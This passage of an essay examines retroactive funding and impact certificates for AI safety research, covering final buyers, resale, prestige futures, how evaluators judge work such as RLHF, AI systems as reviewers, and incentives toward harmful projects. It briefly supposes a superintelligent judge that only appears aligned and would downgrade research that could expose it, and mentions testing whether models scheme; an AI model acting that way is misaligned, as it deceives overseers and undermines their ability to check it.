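A simpler remedy is to let funders choose first, giving ordinary grants to projects like Alice's and leaving the rest to the market. Alexander's grants programme did roughly this in 2024, when he funded some applications directly and offered the others a place in the certificate round. An investor who made money on one of these projects had found a good one that Alexander had passed over.

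The retroactive funder has to decide what price to pay for finished work. Suppose its weakest grants do 10 units of good per dollar and its average grant does 14. If it pays a dollar for every 10 units of good that finished work has done, each certificate is only as good a purchase as its weakest grants. If it moved much of its budget into certificates at that price, it would do less good than before.

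### The last buyer

Someone who doesn't want to resell the certificate has to buy it eventually, and for AI safety there may be only a few such buyers. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that investors rely on a single large foundation, which then gets a more cautious chief executive and funds only two thirds as many projects. The chance of a sale would fall by a third, and the payment that investors need for the $20,000 conference would rise from $40,000 to $60,000, even though the conference would be no worse. If the foundation left the field, certificates for good work could become worthless.

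When he wrote this in 2022, he had two large funders in mind as possible buyers: Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's whole team had resigned in an open letter, which said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The fund had also been paying for the development of impact markets. Drescher's project had a grant through its regranting programme, and according to *What happened to impact markets?* the fund had approved $500,000 in about April 2022 for the charity that became Manifund.

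The broken promises were for prospective grants, and the recipients at least had commitments addressed to them. An investor who had bought certificates hoping to sell them to the Future Fund would probably have had only a public statement of interest. She would also have lost on all her certificates at once, however many projects they covered, because they all depended on the same buyer.

Spreading the risk over several buyers helps a lot if they are independent. A funder with a 5% chance of disappearing each year has a 36% chance of surviving for twenty years. With four such funders, the chance that at least one survives is 83%. But Astral Codex Ten notes that the funders in effective altruism are tightly knit and have similar values. A scandal, a fall in one industry's share prices or a change in intellectual fashion could affect all four at once.

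A funder could instead commit itself by placing the money in a trust. This protects investors if the funder goes bankrupt or gets a new chief executive who would rather fund malaria work. Investors still depend on the trustees' judgement, because someone has to decide which AI safety work was valuable. Precise terms would limit the trustees' discretion, but they encourage people to meet the terms by doing as little as possible. Alexander's example is a promise of $500 for each person successfully educated about rationality, which would reward teaching each of them the bare minimum. Loose terms avoid that problem, but investors then have to guess how the trustees will judge the work.

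Hypercerts points out that because the record of a claim persists, anyone can commit money at any time to evaluating it later. A foundation could do this cheaply now. The commitment would ensure that someone examines the work, but not that anyone pays for it.

Manifund's retrospective suggests a more distant buyer: "Probably, the final retro buyer of impact will be God." Its alternative is an aligned artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that shares their aims. Such a system might be able to work out who had helped make it safe, and might choose to reward them. The remark is partly a joke, and an investor can't use it in the formula, because nobody can estimate *q* or *V* for a buyer that doesn't exist and has promised nothing. In a comment on *What happened to impact markets?*, a reader objects that the incentive is weak if people aren't certain that anyone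 will pay for good work, and that most of the funded work would have happened anyway.

The possibility of a catastrophe affects this calculation less than one might expect, because if AI destroys civilisation, shares and government bonds will pay nothing, just like the certificate. An investor who cares only about money will therefore compare investments in the futures where she can still spend it. Drescher saw this as a danger, because such an investor has no financial reason to avoid making the catastrophe more likely.

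### Chains of resale

An investor can sell a certificate before the final buyer appears. For example, she can sell it after five years to someone else, who sells it five years later, and so on. Drescher even argued that investors and retroactive funders differ only in how much they care about profit.

Resale lowers the price the last buyer has to pay only if an earlier holder accepts a lower return. If four people hold the conference certificate for five years each and all require 10% a year, the last buyer has to pay $269,000, the same as if one person had held it for twenty years. If a foundation instead buys the certificate after five years for $64,000 and accepts 5% a year, it can sell after another fifteen years for $134,000, half the earlier figure. The foundation has in effect subsidised the project by giving up the higher return it could have earned elsewhere.

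Certificates can also lose their value, for instance if other researchers find an error in a paper. Drescher imagined a later funder buying from an earlier one after one in five projects had lost their value, and suggested that it might pay 120% of the earlier price. It would have to pay 125% just to make up for those losses, without any return for waiting. If five years had passed and the earlier funder wanted 10% a year, the price would have to be about double.

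She also suggested that start-up founders could join the chain. A founder who can't yet afford to fund research would promise to use some of her profit, if her company succeeds, to buy certificates from retro funders she trusts. The promise costs her little because she pays only if she becomes rich, but the certificate holders also get paid only if that happens. If nine start-ups in ten fail, *q* is 10% at best, and the $40,000 payment for the conference would have to rise to at least $400,000.

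### What a researcher can learn from the price

Suppose that certificates for AI safety papers trade regularly, and the price of one paper's certificate has fallen by a third over the past year. Informed people may now think less of the paper, but interest rates may also have risen, or investors may have lost some confidence in the foundation they expect to buy the certificate. If that purchase is twenty years away, a rise in the foundation's yearly risk of disappearing from 5% to 7% would alone lower the price by about 35%.

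Comparing the prices of two certificates is more informative. If two papers have the same likely buyer and payment date, the interest rate and the risk of losing the buyer affect both prices equally. If one certificate then costs three times as much as the other, the difference comes from what investors think the buyer will pay for each. A researcher deciding which of two lines of work to continue could use that comparison, even if neither price meant much on its own.

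However, she learns only what investors expect the buyer to think. If they think the next head of the foundation will prefer technical research to policy work, the price of certificates for policy work will fall, even though nobody has discovered anything about policy. The distortion can be greater with several possible buyers, because a certificate goes to whoever will pay the most for it. If nine funders will probably consider a method worthless and a tenth will pay $1 million, the price will reflect only the tenth funder's opinion.

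When certificates can be resold, an investor who plans to sell in five years must also guess what the next investor will pay, which depends on what that investor expects from the one after. If all of them expect a careful evaluation at the end, their guesses depend on what it will find, and a trader who studies the work can profit by correcting a mistaken price. If nobody is sure who will evaluate the work or when, a price can stay high for years because people expect it to. Investors can also make money by changing the final buyer's mind. Astral Codex Ten compares the worst case of this to the soft influence that defence contractors have over the US military.

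### Hanson's prestige futures

In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes a market designed for much longer delays. Traders would buy and sell assets tied to individual scholars, and each asset would pay according to how historians in the distant future rate that scholar's work. Patrons would subsidise the trading to give people a reason to take part. Universities and funders could then consult today's prices when deciding whom to hire, invite or support.

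In Hanson's scheme, traders bet on how historians will rate the research, and the ratings settle the bets, so the scheme doesn't need a last buyer who wants the credit for the research. The researcher benefits indirectly, when an employer or a foundation sees a high price and offers her a job or a grant. Her support therefore comes in advance, as it does now, and only the traders have to wait for the ratings.

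Hanson would rather have historians evaluate scholars in the distant future than in the near future, although distant historians will know less about the present. They will see which ideas proved fruitful, and they may have better tools for tracing who influenced whom. There will also be more money to pay them, because money invested now will have grown. Ignoring taxes, one dollar grows to a million in 204 years at 7% a year after inflation, which was the average return on large American companies' shares from 1871 to 2021. To save effort, the historians could evaluate a random 1% of scholars, chosen in related groups, with prices conditional on an evaluation taking place. Hanson's *Reforming Academic Incentives* describes a version in which experts chosen a hundred years from now judge which current research had the most valuable results.

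Hanson would ask the historians to rank scholars against each other, which is easier than scoring each on an absolute scale. They would give credit for helping the world find out what is true on important topics, so a scholar who was influential but wrong might lose credit. They would also judge how influential each person ought to have been, to correct for those who got ahead through academic politics. Payments could rise steeply near the top of the ranking, so a researcher with a small chance of a great discovery could have a higher price than a steadier colleague who will probably rank above her.

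Because academics might dislike such a blunt ranking of people, Overcoming Bias also offers a version in which the historians rate papers and books. A scholar's total would be roughly the sum of her works' ratings. A retro funder would need similar ratings for AI safety certificates, which also attach to particular pieces of work.

Hanson expects the prices to put pressure on academic institutions. In *More Academic Prestige Futures* (Overcoming Bias), he imagines asking professors who ignore the market why they don't trade in it, if their judgment of who deserves a job is really more accurate than the prices. Some scholars would buy their own assets to push the price up. He thinks other traders would expect this and push the price back down, and that their chance to profit would bring more money into the market.

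A reader objected that researchers would learn which features go with a high price and imitate them, perhaps by dropping inconvenient data or inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Few people repeat studies, so a false finding could keep a high price for years and attract further research. The reader cited one genetic variant that more than 1,400 studies linked to depression and other conditions before a large study found it useless. The reply was that academics already behave this way, and that the market would still be an improvement if it didn't make the problem worse. The reader also allowed that the market might encourage good habits, such as sharing data or registering a study's methods in advance.

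Long delays are less of a problem here than in an impact market if the money behind each asset is invested in shares until the historians report. A trader then earns the ordinary return on shares while she waits, plus or minus any profit or loss from her own judgement. A retro funder could copy this by putting its promised payment into an index fund and leaving all the growth to the eventual holder of the certificate. Traders will still sell long before the evaluation, since none of them will live to see it, and prices will depend on a longer chain of resales than any Drescher described.

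Hanson proposes starting with a modest trial in which several teams of historians would separately rank scholars from a few centuries ago, and patrons could compare the results. If the teams disagreed widely about the eighteenth century, there would be little point in betting on how future historians will rank scholars of the twenty-first. Agreement would give the market something stable to predict, but it would not show whether traders can predict it, because everyone in the trial would already know how the eighteenth century turned out.

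## What later evaluators can know about AI safety work

Every retroactive funding scheme, including Hanson's, relies on evaluators who know more after the work than anyone knew before it. In *Projections vs. Evaluations*, Christiano and Grace (2015) argued that evaluating charitable projects in general after the fact also takes less work than forecasting, and that it rewards people for their results rather than their fundraising. In AI safety, how much evaluators learn by waiting depends on what they want to find out.

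A later evaluator may want to know whether the work was sound, meaning that other people who repeat it get the same result, or whether AI laboratories, regulators or other researchers used it. She may also want to know how much it changed the risk of catastrophe, compared with what would have happened without it. A retroactive funder cares about this effect on risk, and soundness and use are only proxies for it.

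### After one year, five years and twenty

Whether the work is sound becomes clear first, if anyone checks. Many AI research ideas look promising and then fail, and according to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the only way to find out is to implement them. A finished project has already been implemented, so its evaluator has an advantage over a grantmaker reading a proposal. Within a year, another team can usually rerun the experiments if the original team has released its code and the same AI model is still available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, mentions an attempt to replicate 18 published studies centred on language models, in which none of the studies that would run reproduced fully.

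After five years, an evaluator can also see whether the result holds for newer models. After twenty years, she will probably know little more about the original experiment, and she may know less if the company that owned the model has withdrawn it.

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose a mistake that everyone makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some alignment research is so hard to supervise that it will contain systematic errors nobody detects, whether people or AI systems do the research. Because researchers share biases, ten teams could all confirm that a test for deception works and all miss the same flaw in it.

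Evaluators need longer to judge whether a method is being used. After one year, two laboratories may be trying it, and after five it should be clear whether they kept it. After twenty years, the method may be so common that nobody remembers where it came from.

The effect on risk is much harder to establish. After one year, an evaluator has little evidence beyond the argument in the original proposal. After five years, she may know something about the danger itself, such as whether deployed AI systems deceive the people who oversee them and whether the proposed method detects the deception. After twenty years, she may know what happened, but she still has to estimate what would have happened without the work.

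A funder that mainly wants to reward sound research that others use therefore has little reason to wait more than about five years. Waiting twenty years makes sense only to learn what the extra time might reveal about risk, and an investor who requires a 10% annual return would then need roughly four times the payment needed at five years.

### Proxies for five kinds of work

| Kind of work | Best proxy | How it misleads | Years until it is informative |
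|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and software tools | Laboratories or government institutes use them in tests that affect decisions | Users may not say so, and a laboratory may prefer a test its models pass | 1 to 3 |
| Empirical findings about alignment | Other teams replicate them, including on newer models | A finding can be true of today's models and irrelevant to more dangerous ones | 1 to 5 |
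| Theory | Researchers outside the original group derive experiments or methods from it | A small school can keep itself busy with a wrong idea | 5 to 20 |
| Policy work | A government adopts and enforces a rule that follows the proposal | Several groups claim the same rule, which may not lower the risk | 2 to 10 |
| Training of researchers | Graduates do good safety work, compared with similar applicants who missed a place | Able people might have entered the field anyway | About 5 |

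The waiting times are rough guesses. Each proxy also needs someone to collect the evidence, which is harder than the table suggests.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* considered 18 public funding proposals in AI safety open at the end of July 2026, and needed a concrete outcome to forecast. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining how AI models behave, the outcome was that a frontier laboratory or government institute would document its use of the tools in an official model evaluation. In FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, the main obstacle to this outcome is getting public credit. Many of these organisations already use the tools privately, but they usually name their evaluation partners rather than the makers of the software. A retro funder that counted only public mentions would underpay Transluce. It could ask the laboratories in confidence, but then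 nobody else could check the answers.

Evaluators can more easily find out how much funding a project later raised. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund looks back at $335,000 that three of its regrantors, who give away money on a donor's behalf, gave to Apollo Research in 2023. Apollo tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. It has grown from eight people to about forty and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million for a for-profit company in 2026, and infers a roughly tenfold return in impact. The growth is good evidence that people want Apollo's tests. But investors in a company pay for the profits they expect, which could be large even if the tests did little to prevent a catastrophe. Apollo also had $2 million from other funders before Manifund's money arrived.

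Theoretical research may produce no measurable results for years, so funders rely on endorsements instead. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes an early grant for developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Two respected researchers had endorsed the agenda, and the team went on to found Timaeus and attract much more money. Manifund saw the early grant as a signal to other funders. If it was, their later grants are weaker evidence that the theory is good, because some of those funders were following Manifund's judgement.

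Signatures are a common proxy in policy work. For ControlAI, a campaign group, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* chose a sitting parliamentarian's signature on a public campaign statement. Anyone can check for a signature, but it doesn't mean a law will follow. The forecasts considered each project with no donation, with part of the money and with all of it, so the differences between them estimate what a donor would change. That record would be useful to an evaluator in 2031. But the exercise left out projects that didn't fit this kind of outcome, and a retro funder with the same rule would never pay them. These included Mox, a community resource, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness.

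Training programmes offer an unusually good chance to estimate counterfactual impact. Suppose a programme has 40 places, and five years later 24 of its graduates work on AI safety, as do 18 of the 40 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme probably added about six people to the field. To make this comparison possible, the organisers would have to track the applicants they rejected, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether the six additional people did useful work.

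### Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began as safety research and became a standard part of commercial AI. Evaluators have far more evidence about it than about most work in the field, so it is a good test of how much they can learn by waiting.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to raise the score it receives for its actions. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the right score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A simple score might also reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and the paper connected this to concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems.

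Their method asked people to compare examples instead. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward. With rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip that is ahead by one point has a 73% chance. The system then learned to maximise the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

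A judge in 2018 could have rerun these experiments on video games and simulated robots, but she would have found little use of the method elsewhere. Christiano had tried it on language models in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI did not finish its first full project of that kind until 2019. To estimate the effect on risk, the judge would have had to rely on Christiano's reasoning. He thought that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people evaluating what it does, and that researchers needed a working basic version before they could study its failures. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to had considered the approach impractical.

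OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Around that time, Christiano defended his earlier work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same technical ingredients as RLHF. He thought RLHF would have been developed eventually anyway, and that the benefit was having it earlier. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

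In the comments, Oliver Habryka argued that the harm was much larger. He valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that OpenAI could have got a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good dialogues, and that the public had not noticed how capable language models had become. They disagreed less once Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. But Christiano still guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

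Much of the argument was about counterfactuals. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so a forceful argument against RLHF might have stopped him too. Habryka also cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as a product that had apparently not been trained with RLHF and was not commercially viable. Others blamed Sydney's problems on poor training data. Even with both chatbots in public use, the participants could not agree on what RLHF had contributed.

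Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and that if not, they had done harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. The objection he found most compelling was that much of the follow-up research didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He had expected some of the follow-up methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

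Suppose a retroactive funder values a widely used alignment method at $2 million for each year sooner that a piece of research made it available. The invented figures below show where judges would disagree about how much the funder should have paid.

| Judge | Chance of wide use | Time gained | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 5 years | $1 million |
| 2023, agrees with Christiano | Certain | 3 years | $6 million |
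| 2023, thinks safety researchers could have waited | Certain | 1 year | $2 million |
| 2023, agrees with Habryka | Certain | Any | Nothing |

A judge in 2018 is mainly uncertain about whether anyone will use the method. By 2023 it is widely used, but the possible payments now range from nothing to $6 million. Widespread use increases the work's effect, whether a judge thinks that effect is good or bad.

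A judge in 2026 has three more years of evidence, but most of it shows that RLHF is used, which nobody doubted in 2023. She could pay for an experiment that trains the same language model with and without human feedback, which might settle how much better RLHF made the product. She still wouldn't know what Schulman's team would have built instead, or how investors would have reacted to a slightly worse chatbot. She also can't yet say whether the methods that build on RLHF will work for systems more capable than the people judging them. In May 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* still described aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem. Her range is therefore much the same as in 2023. If she gives the three views equal weight, she pays about $2.7 million, the same as she would have paid then.

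### What a catastrophe, or its absence, would show

The final outcome will do little to settle such disputes. Suppose a research programme either cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would make it enormously valuable, or had no effect, and an evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. If no catastrophe happens, she should raise her probability that the programme cut the risk from 50% to only 50.3%.

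Even if a working programme would have removed the danger entirely, the good outcome should raise the evaluator's confidence that it worked only from 50% to 52.6%, because there was a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe without it. The outcome is even weaker evidence about which of a hundred projects deserves the credit, since it is the same for all of them.

A catastrophe would be slightly more informative. In the first example, it should lower her confidence from 50% to 47.4%. It would not prove the programme useless, because the programme left most of the risk in place. There may also be nobody left to make or receive payments. After a lesser disaster, survivors could investigate which precautions had failed, as investigators do after an air crash.

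Evaluators could learn more from near misses, because there may be many of them. Suppose laboratories record 40 cases in which they stopped a dangerous model before release, and one test detected the danger first in 30 of them. An evaluator could check how many of those 30 the other tests would have caught. If they would have caught 25, that test made a difference in five cases. This count is a far better basis for a payment than the survival of civilisation, though it depends on laboratories reporting their near misses honestly.

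### Hindsight and early results

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, could affect how a judge values the 2017 paper on RLHF in two ways. She might conclude that anyone should have seen the paper's importance, and pay generously for its authors' foresight. Or she might decide that RLHF was bound to happen, and give them almost no credit for bringing it about. A judge can guard against this bias by reading predictions made at the time, if any were recorded.

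A judge who pays early has to guess instead what the early results will lead to. The economist David Rhys-Bernard tested how well people make such guesses, using seven randomised trials in which researchers had followed participants for at least five years. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes the design. Forecasters could see results from about two years after a trial began and had to predict the results after five to ten. The long-run results were due soon, so he could score an eight-year forecast within months.

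An early version of the paper reported 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 respondents. A later version reports 25,980 forecasts from 511 different people, perhaps because many of them took several surveys. Forecasters strongly overestimated how closely the short-run and long-run results would match. Suppose a programme that does $100 better than average after two years typically ends up $30 better after ten. Someone who expects it to be $80 better will pay too much for programmes that start well and too little for those that start slowly.

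All the groups were overconfident. The forecasters with good track records did better than academics when Rhys-Bernard scored the whole range of outcomes they considered possible, but no better at picking the single most likely figure. In the later version, neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Rhys-Bernard wanted 30 experienced forecasters but could not recruit that many at $50 an hour, so the comparison with academics rests on a small group.

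Statistical estimates can also be wrong. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested a technique that uses short-run measurements to estimate a programme's long-run effect. Its estimates were too low on average across nine trials. A funder who used such a technique might underpay for most projects, while one who relied on people's impressions might overpay for the early leaders. Evaluators of AI safety research will probably make less accurate estimates than these researchers did, because they usually lack the control groups and measurable outcomes, such as income, that the trials had.

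*Forecasting Social Science* examined 100 research projects and had results for 66 of them. Forecasters tended to overestimate the effects, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Expertise in the field did not help. If a foundation can learn a fair amount by averaging many people's forecasts before it makes a grant, a retrospective evaluation adds less than its supporters suppose.

### AI systems as evaluators

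Careful evaluation takes time from people who could be doing research. If AI systems could do most of the evaluation, a retro funder could judge thousands of small projects and reassess them every year. Tests in 2026 suggest that AI systems are more useful for checking whether work is sound than for deciding how important it is.

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) had AI agents reproduce findings from 20 published papers based on an American cancer registry. The agents then looked for reasonable alternative choices in each analysis and reran it with them to see whether the conclusion changed. They flagged potentially consequential choices in 9.5% of the findings they had fully reproduced, and left the final judgement to experts. An evaluator of empirical AI safety papers could use the same procedure wherever the data and code are public.

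A failed reproduction is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an AI agent called Faraday replicated claims from a number of papers but failed on several that its developers had good reason to trust. A retro funder should not refuse payment just because an agent like Faraday could not repeat an experiment, since the agent may have given up too soon. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests agents on the claims of machine learning papers, notes that agents tend to stop early, though the most common failures become rarer as the agents improve.

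AI systems can also write useful reviews. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the best human reviewer's for 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but more of their points were wrong.

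Besides finding a paper's faults, a retro funder has to tell whether it is excellent or only good, because it may want to pay ten times as much for an excellent paper. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three AI models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, which accepts some papers as posters and chooses a smaller number for talks. Human ratings differed between these two groups, but none of the models reproduced the difference. Two of the models rated the papers chosen for talks lower than the human reviewers did.

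The results for research proposals were similar. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the best AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of a human panel, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The AI judges did not consistently separate strong proposals from weak ones, especially on criteria that call for broader scientific judgement. Human reviewers may also be wrong, so agreement with them is only a proxy for accuracy. But a foundation that relied on these AI judges would have little basis for the large differences in payment that retroactive funding is supposed to produce.

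According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, audits found that AI reviewers overrate papers written by language models and penalise criticism and warnings about risks. Safety papers often consist largely of such warnings. Researchers who know how an AI reviewer scores papers can also have a language model rewrite theirs to suit it.

AI systems increasingly do the research as well, and a judge built on the same model as the researcher may make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that research agents share weights, training processes and data, so their errors are correlated. If twenty copies of a model approve of a safety method that another copy invented, the funder has learned much less than it would from two independent human experts. The funder could use AI systems to rerun experiments and collect evidence that others have used the work, then have people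 set the larger payments.

### How AI forecasts change the delay

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI systems will be able to do most of the work that people do range from within a few years to around the middle of the century. How long a retro funder chooses to wait before evaluating work depends a good deal on which forecasts it believes.

Suppose a research project finishes at the end of 2026 and such systems arrive in 2029. The foundation can review the project in 2027 and 2028 and still change what it funds next. A review in 2031 would come too late to redirect anything, although the promise of a 2031 payment could still motivate someone in 2026. If the systems arrive in 2050, the foundation has time to review the project four times at five-year intervals, the last in 2046, and can learn from each review.

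If very capable AI systems arrive early, some of the evidence will also arrive sooner. An evaluator could find out in 2029 whether a method for detecting deception works on such systems, when she might otherwise have waited until 2050. On the short forecast, the twenty-year delay that makes certificates so expensive could shrink to three or four years. She would still have to work out what would have happened without the method, and investors might doubt that a foundation's promises will mean much in a world that has changed so quickly.

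A foundation that can't choose between these forecasts could divide the payment. It might promise $200,000 for a paper, then pay $50,000 after one year if another team has replicated the result and $100,000 once two laboratories use the method. The last $50,000 could wait for evidence from more capable systems. The researcher would get three-quarters of the money based on proxies, so the foundation would have to be willing to reward replication and adoption for their own sake.

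### A future AI as the final judge

If an aligned superintelligence became the last buyer of certificates, as some supporters suggest, it would also be the final judge. It could read everything researchers have written and trace ideas from one paper to another. It might also understand the danger well enough to say which precautions mattered. It could presumably work out whether the RLHF methods that grew from the 2017 paper had helped make it safe.

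It would have more trouble with the counterfactual. Whether Schulman would have given up RLHF if someone had argued against it depends on conversations that nobody recorded and on a decision he never had to make. A more intelligent judge could give a better estimate, but it can't recover evidence that no longer exists. Laboratories could help it, and help human evaluators sooner, by recording which methods they considered, which they rejected and where they first heard of the ones they chose.

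People would also have to be sure that the judge shared their aims. A system that only appeared to share them would have strong reason to praise the safety tests it had passed and to mark down research that might have exposed it. People would need alignment research good enough to determine whether the system shared their aims before they could trust its evaluation of alignment research.

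## Why rewarding only success can favour harmful projects

A retro funder can pay for a good result but can't charge anyone for a bad one. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that investors might therefore fund projects that everyone expects to make the world worse. They think Ryan Carey was probably the first to point this out. Drescher, who had been working with Cotton-Barratt on rules for certificates, called the problem "distribution mismatch", because an investor's possible profits don't match a project's possible effects on the world.

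### The argument

Nobody has to buy a certificate, so its price can't fall below zero. A certificate for a project that achieved nothing is worthless, and so is one for a project that killed thousands of people. In both cases, the investor loses only what she paid. If she cares only about money, she will consider how likely the project is to succeed and what a retroactive funder would then pay, and ignore how bad a failure could be.

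Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm. Its expected value is minus $50,000 before counting the cost, so a careful foundation would not fund it. But if a retro funder pays the full value of good results, the project's certificate has an even chance of being worth $100,000 or nothing. An investor who buys it for $20,000 can expect to receive $50,000, a profit of $30,000. If she requires a 10% annual return, she could wait more than nine years for the payment.

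The certificate would still be worth $50,000 if the possible harm were $200 million. The investor would even prefer this project to one that costs the same and is certain to do $40,000 of good, because the safe project's certificate is worth only $40,000. On average, her choice earns her an extra $10,000 and leaves the world $90,000 worse off.

Astral Codex Ten adds a similar danger to the $1 million malaria project in Senegal, a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. With that risk, the project goes from a benefit of $5 million to an expected loss of $20 million. But an investor who is paid $5 million if the project doesn't cause cancer, and nothing if it does, can still expect $3.75 million.

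Traders who recognise the danger can't correct the price by betting that it will fall. In Ofer's example, a harmful project's certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and will otherwise be worthless. Its price should be $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average. The price is an accurate forecast of what the funder will pay, which isn't the same as the good the project will do.

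Ordinary grants can also go to bad projects, because a project needs only one funder who overrates it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that impact markets make this much worse. The investor in the $20,000 project may agree with everyone else that it's a bad idea but still fund it because it might turn out well.

### Why the problem is serious in AI safety

If the worst a project can do is waste its budget, the investor bears the whole loss when it fails. Many AI safety projects could do more harm than that. A study of how language models plan might help someone build a model that plans better, and a paper on a dangerous capability may teach readers how to use it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also mention outreach campaigns that backfire and work that intensifies competition between AI laboratories.

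Experts often disagree afterwards about whether such work helped, as the dispute over RLHF showed. Ofer doubts that anyone can reliably say whether creating OpenAI or Anthropic was good for the world. Suppose everyone in effective altruism believed that OpenAI would do more harm than good in expectation. Its certificates could still have been worth $100 million when it started, if investors saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for them.

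How often the argument applies depends on how many projects could do serious harm. Ofer thinks that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher called this an unusual opinion. She can usually think of few ways a typical EA Forum post might do harm, and social norms or the police guard against most of those. She may be right about most posts, but a few influential pieces of work could account for most of the good and most of the harm.

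The problem gets worse when harm takes longer to appear than success. The example assumes that the funder sees any harm before it pays. But AI companies might adopt a new training method within two years, while the harm from faster AI progress takes ten years to appear. A funder who pays after two years because companies use the method will see the same encouraging evidence whether the method eventually does good or harm. The certificate for the $20,000 project would then be worth close to $100,000, twice as much as before. Paying early based on proxies shortens the wait, but the funder also pays for some projects before their harm becomes visible.

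### Projects that other funders declined

Ofer also considers projects that ordinary funders would not pay for and that would go ahead only if an impact market existed. Some would be good projects that no foundation had found or had time to assess, and the market's main purpose is to find these. But foundations would have rejected others because they were dangerous, so Ofer expects the group to contain more harmful projects than usual.

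How much rewarding only success favours harmful projects depends on why foundations reject applications. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander could fund only 38 of the 656 applications to an earlier grants programme. With so many rejections, being turned down is weak evidence that a project is dangerous.

Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful, and foundations fund 200 good ones and 5 harmful ones. Of the 795 left for investors, 95 are harmful, or about 12%. That is only slightly above the original 10%, but about five times the 2.4% among the projects that foundations chose. Investors who ignore harm won't reduce this share among the projects they fund, and they'll increase it if the harmful projects also promise the largest payments.

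Selection matters most when certificates use money that would otherwise have gone to grants. Ofer imagines that donors in effective altruism pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years. The pledge leads investors to fund some projects, but it uses money that would have paid for others. Funders would have weighed the possible harms of those other projects and judged them worthwhile, whereas investors pick projects for their chance of a very good outcome. Ofer tentatively thinks this exchange would leave the world worse off. If investors instead bring in money that would never have gone to charity, and retro funders don't cut their grants, the good projects among the 795 are a real gain to weigh against the harmful ones.

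### Paying no more than the ex ante value

Under Drescher's main remedy, which she called "attributed impact", the funder pays for a project's ex ante value or its ex post value, whichever is lower. Ex ante value is the project's expected value, including possible harms, judged by what people could know when it began. Ex post value is its value judged by what happened. Drescher's team suggested a simpler version, in which people must see the impact as "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place".

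Drescher compares funding a reckless project to prescribing a drug for a slight headache when the drug has a 99% chance of being fatal. The doctor acted wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away. The $20,000 project has an ex ante value of minus $50,000, so the funder would pay nothing for it even if it went well. Investors who expect this will not fund the project.

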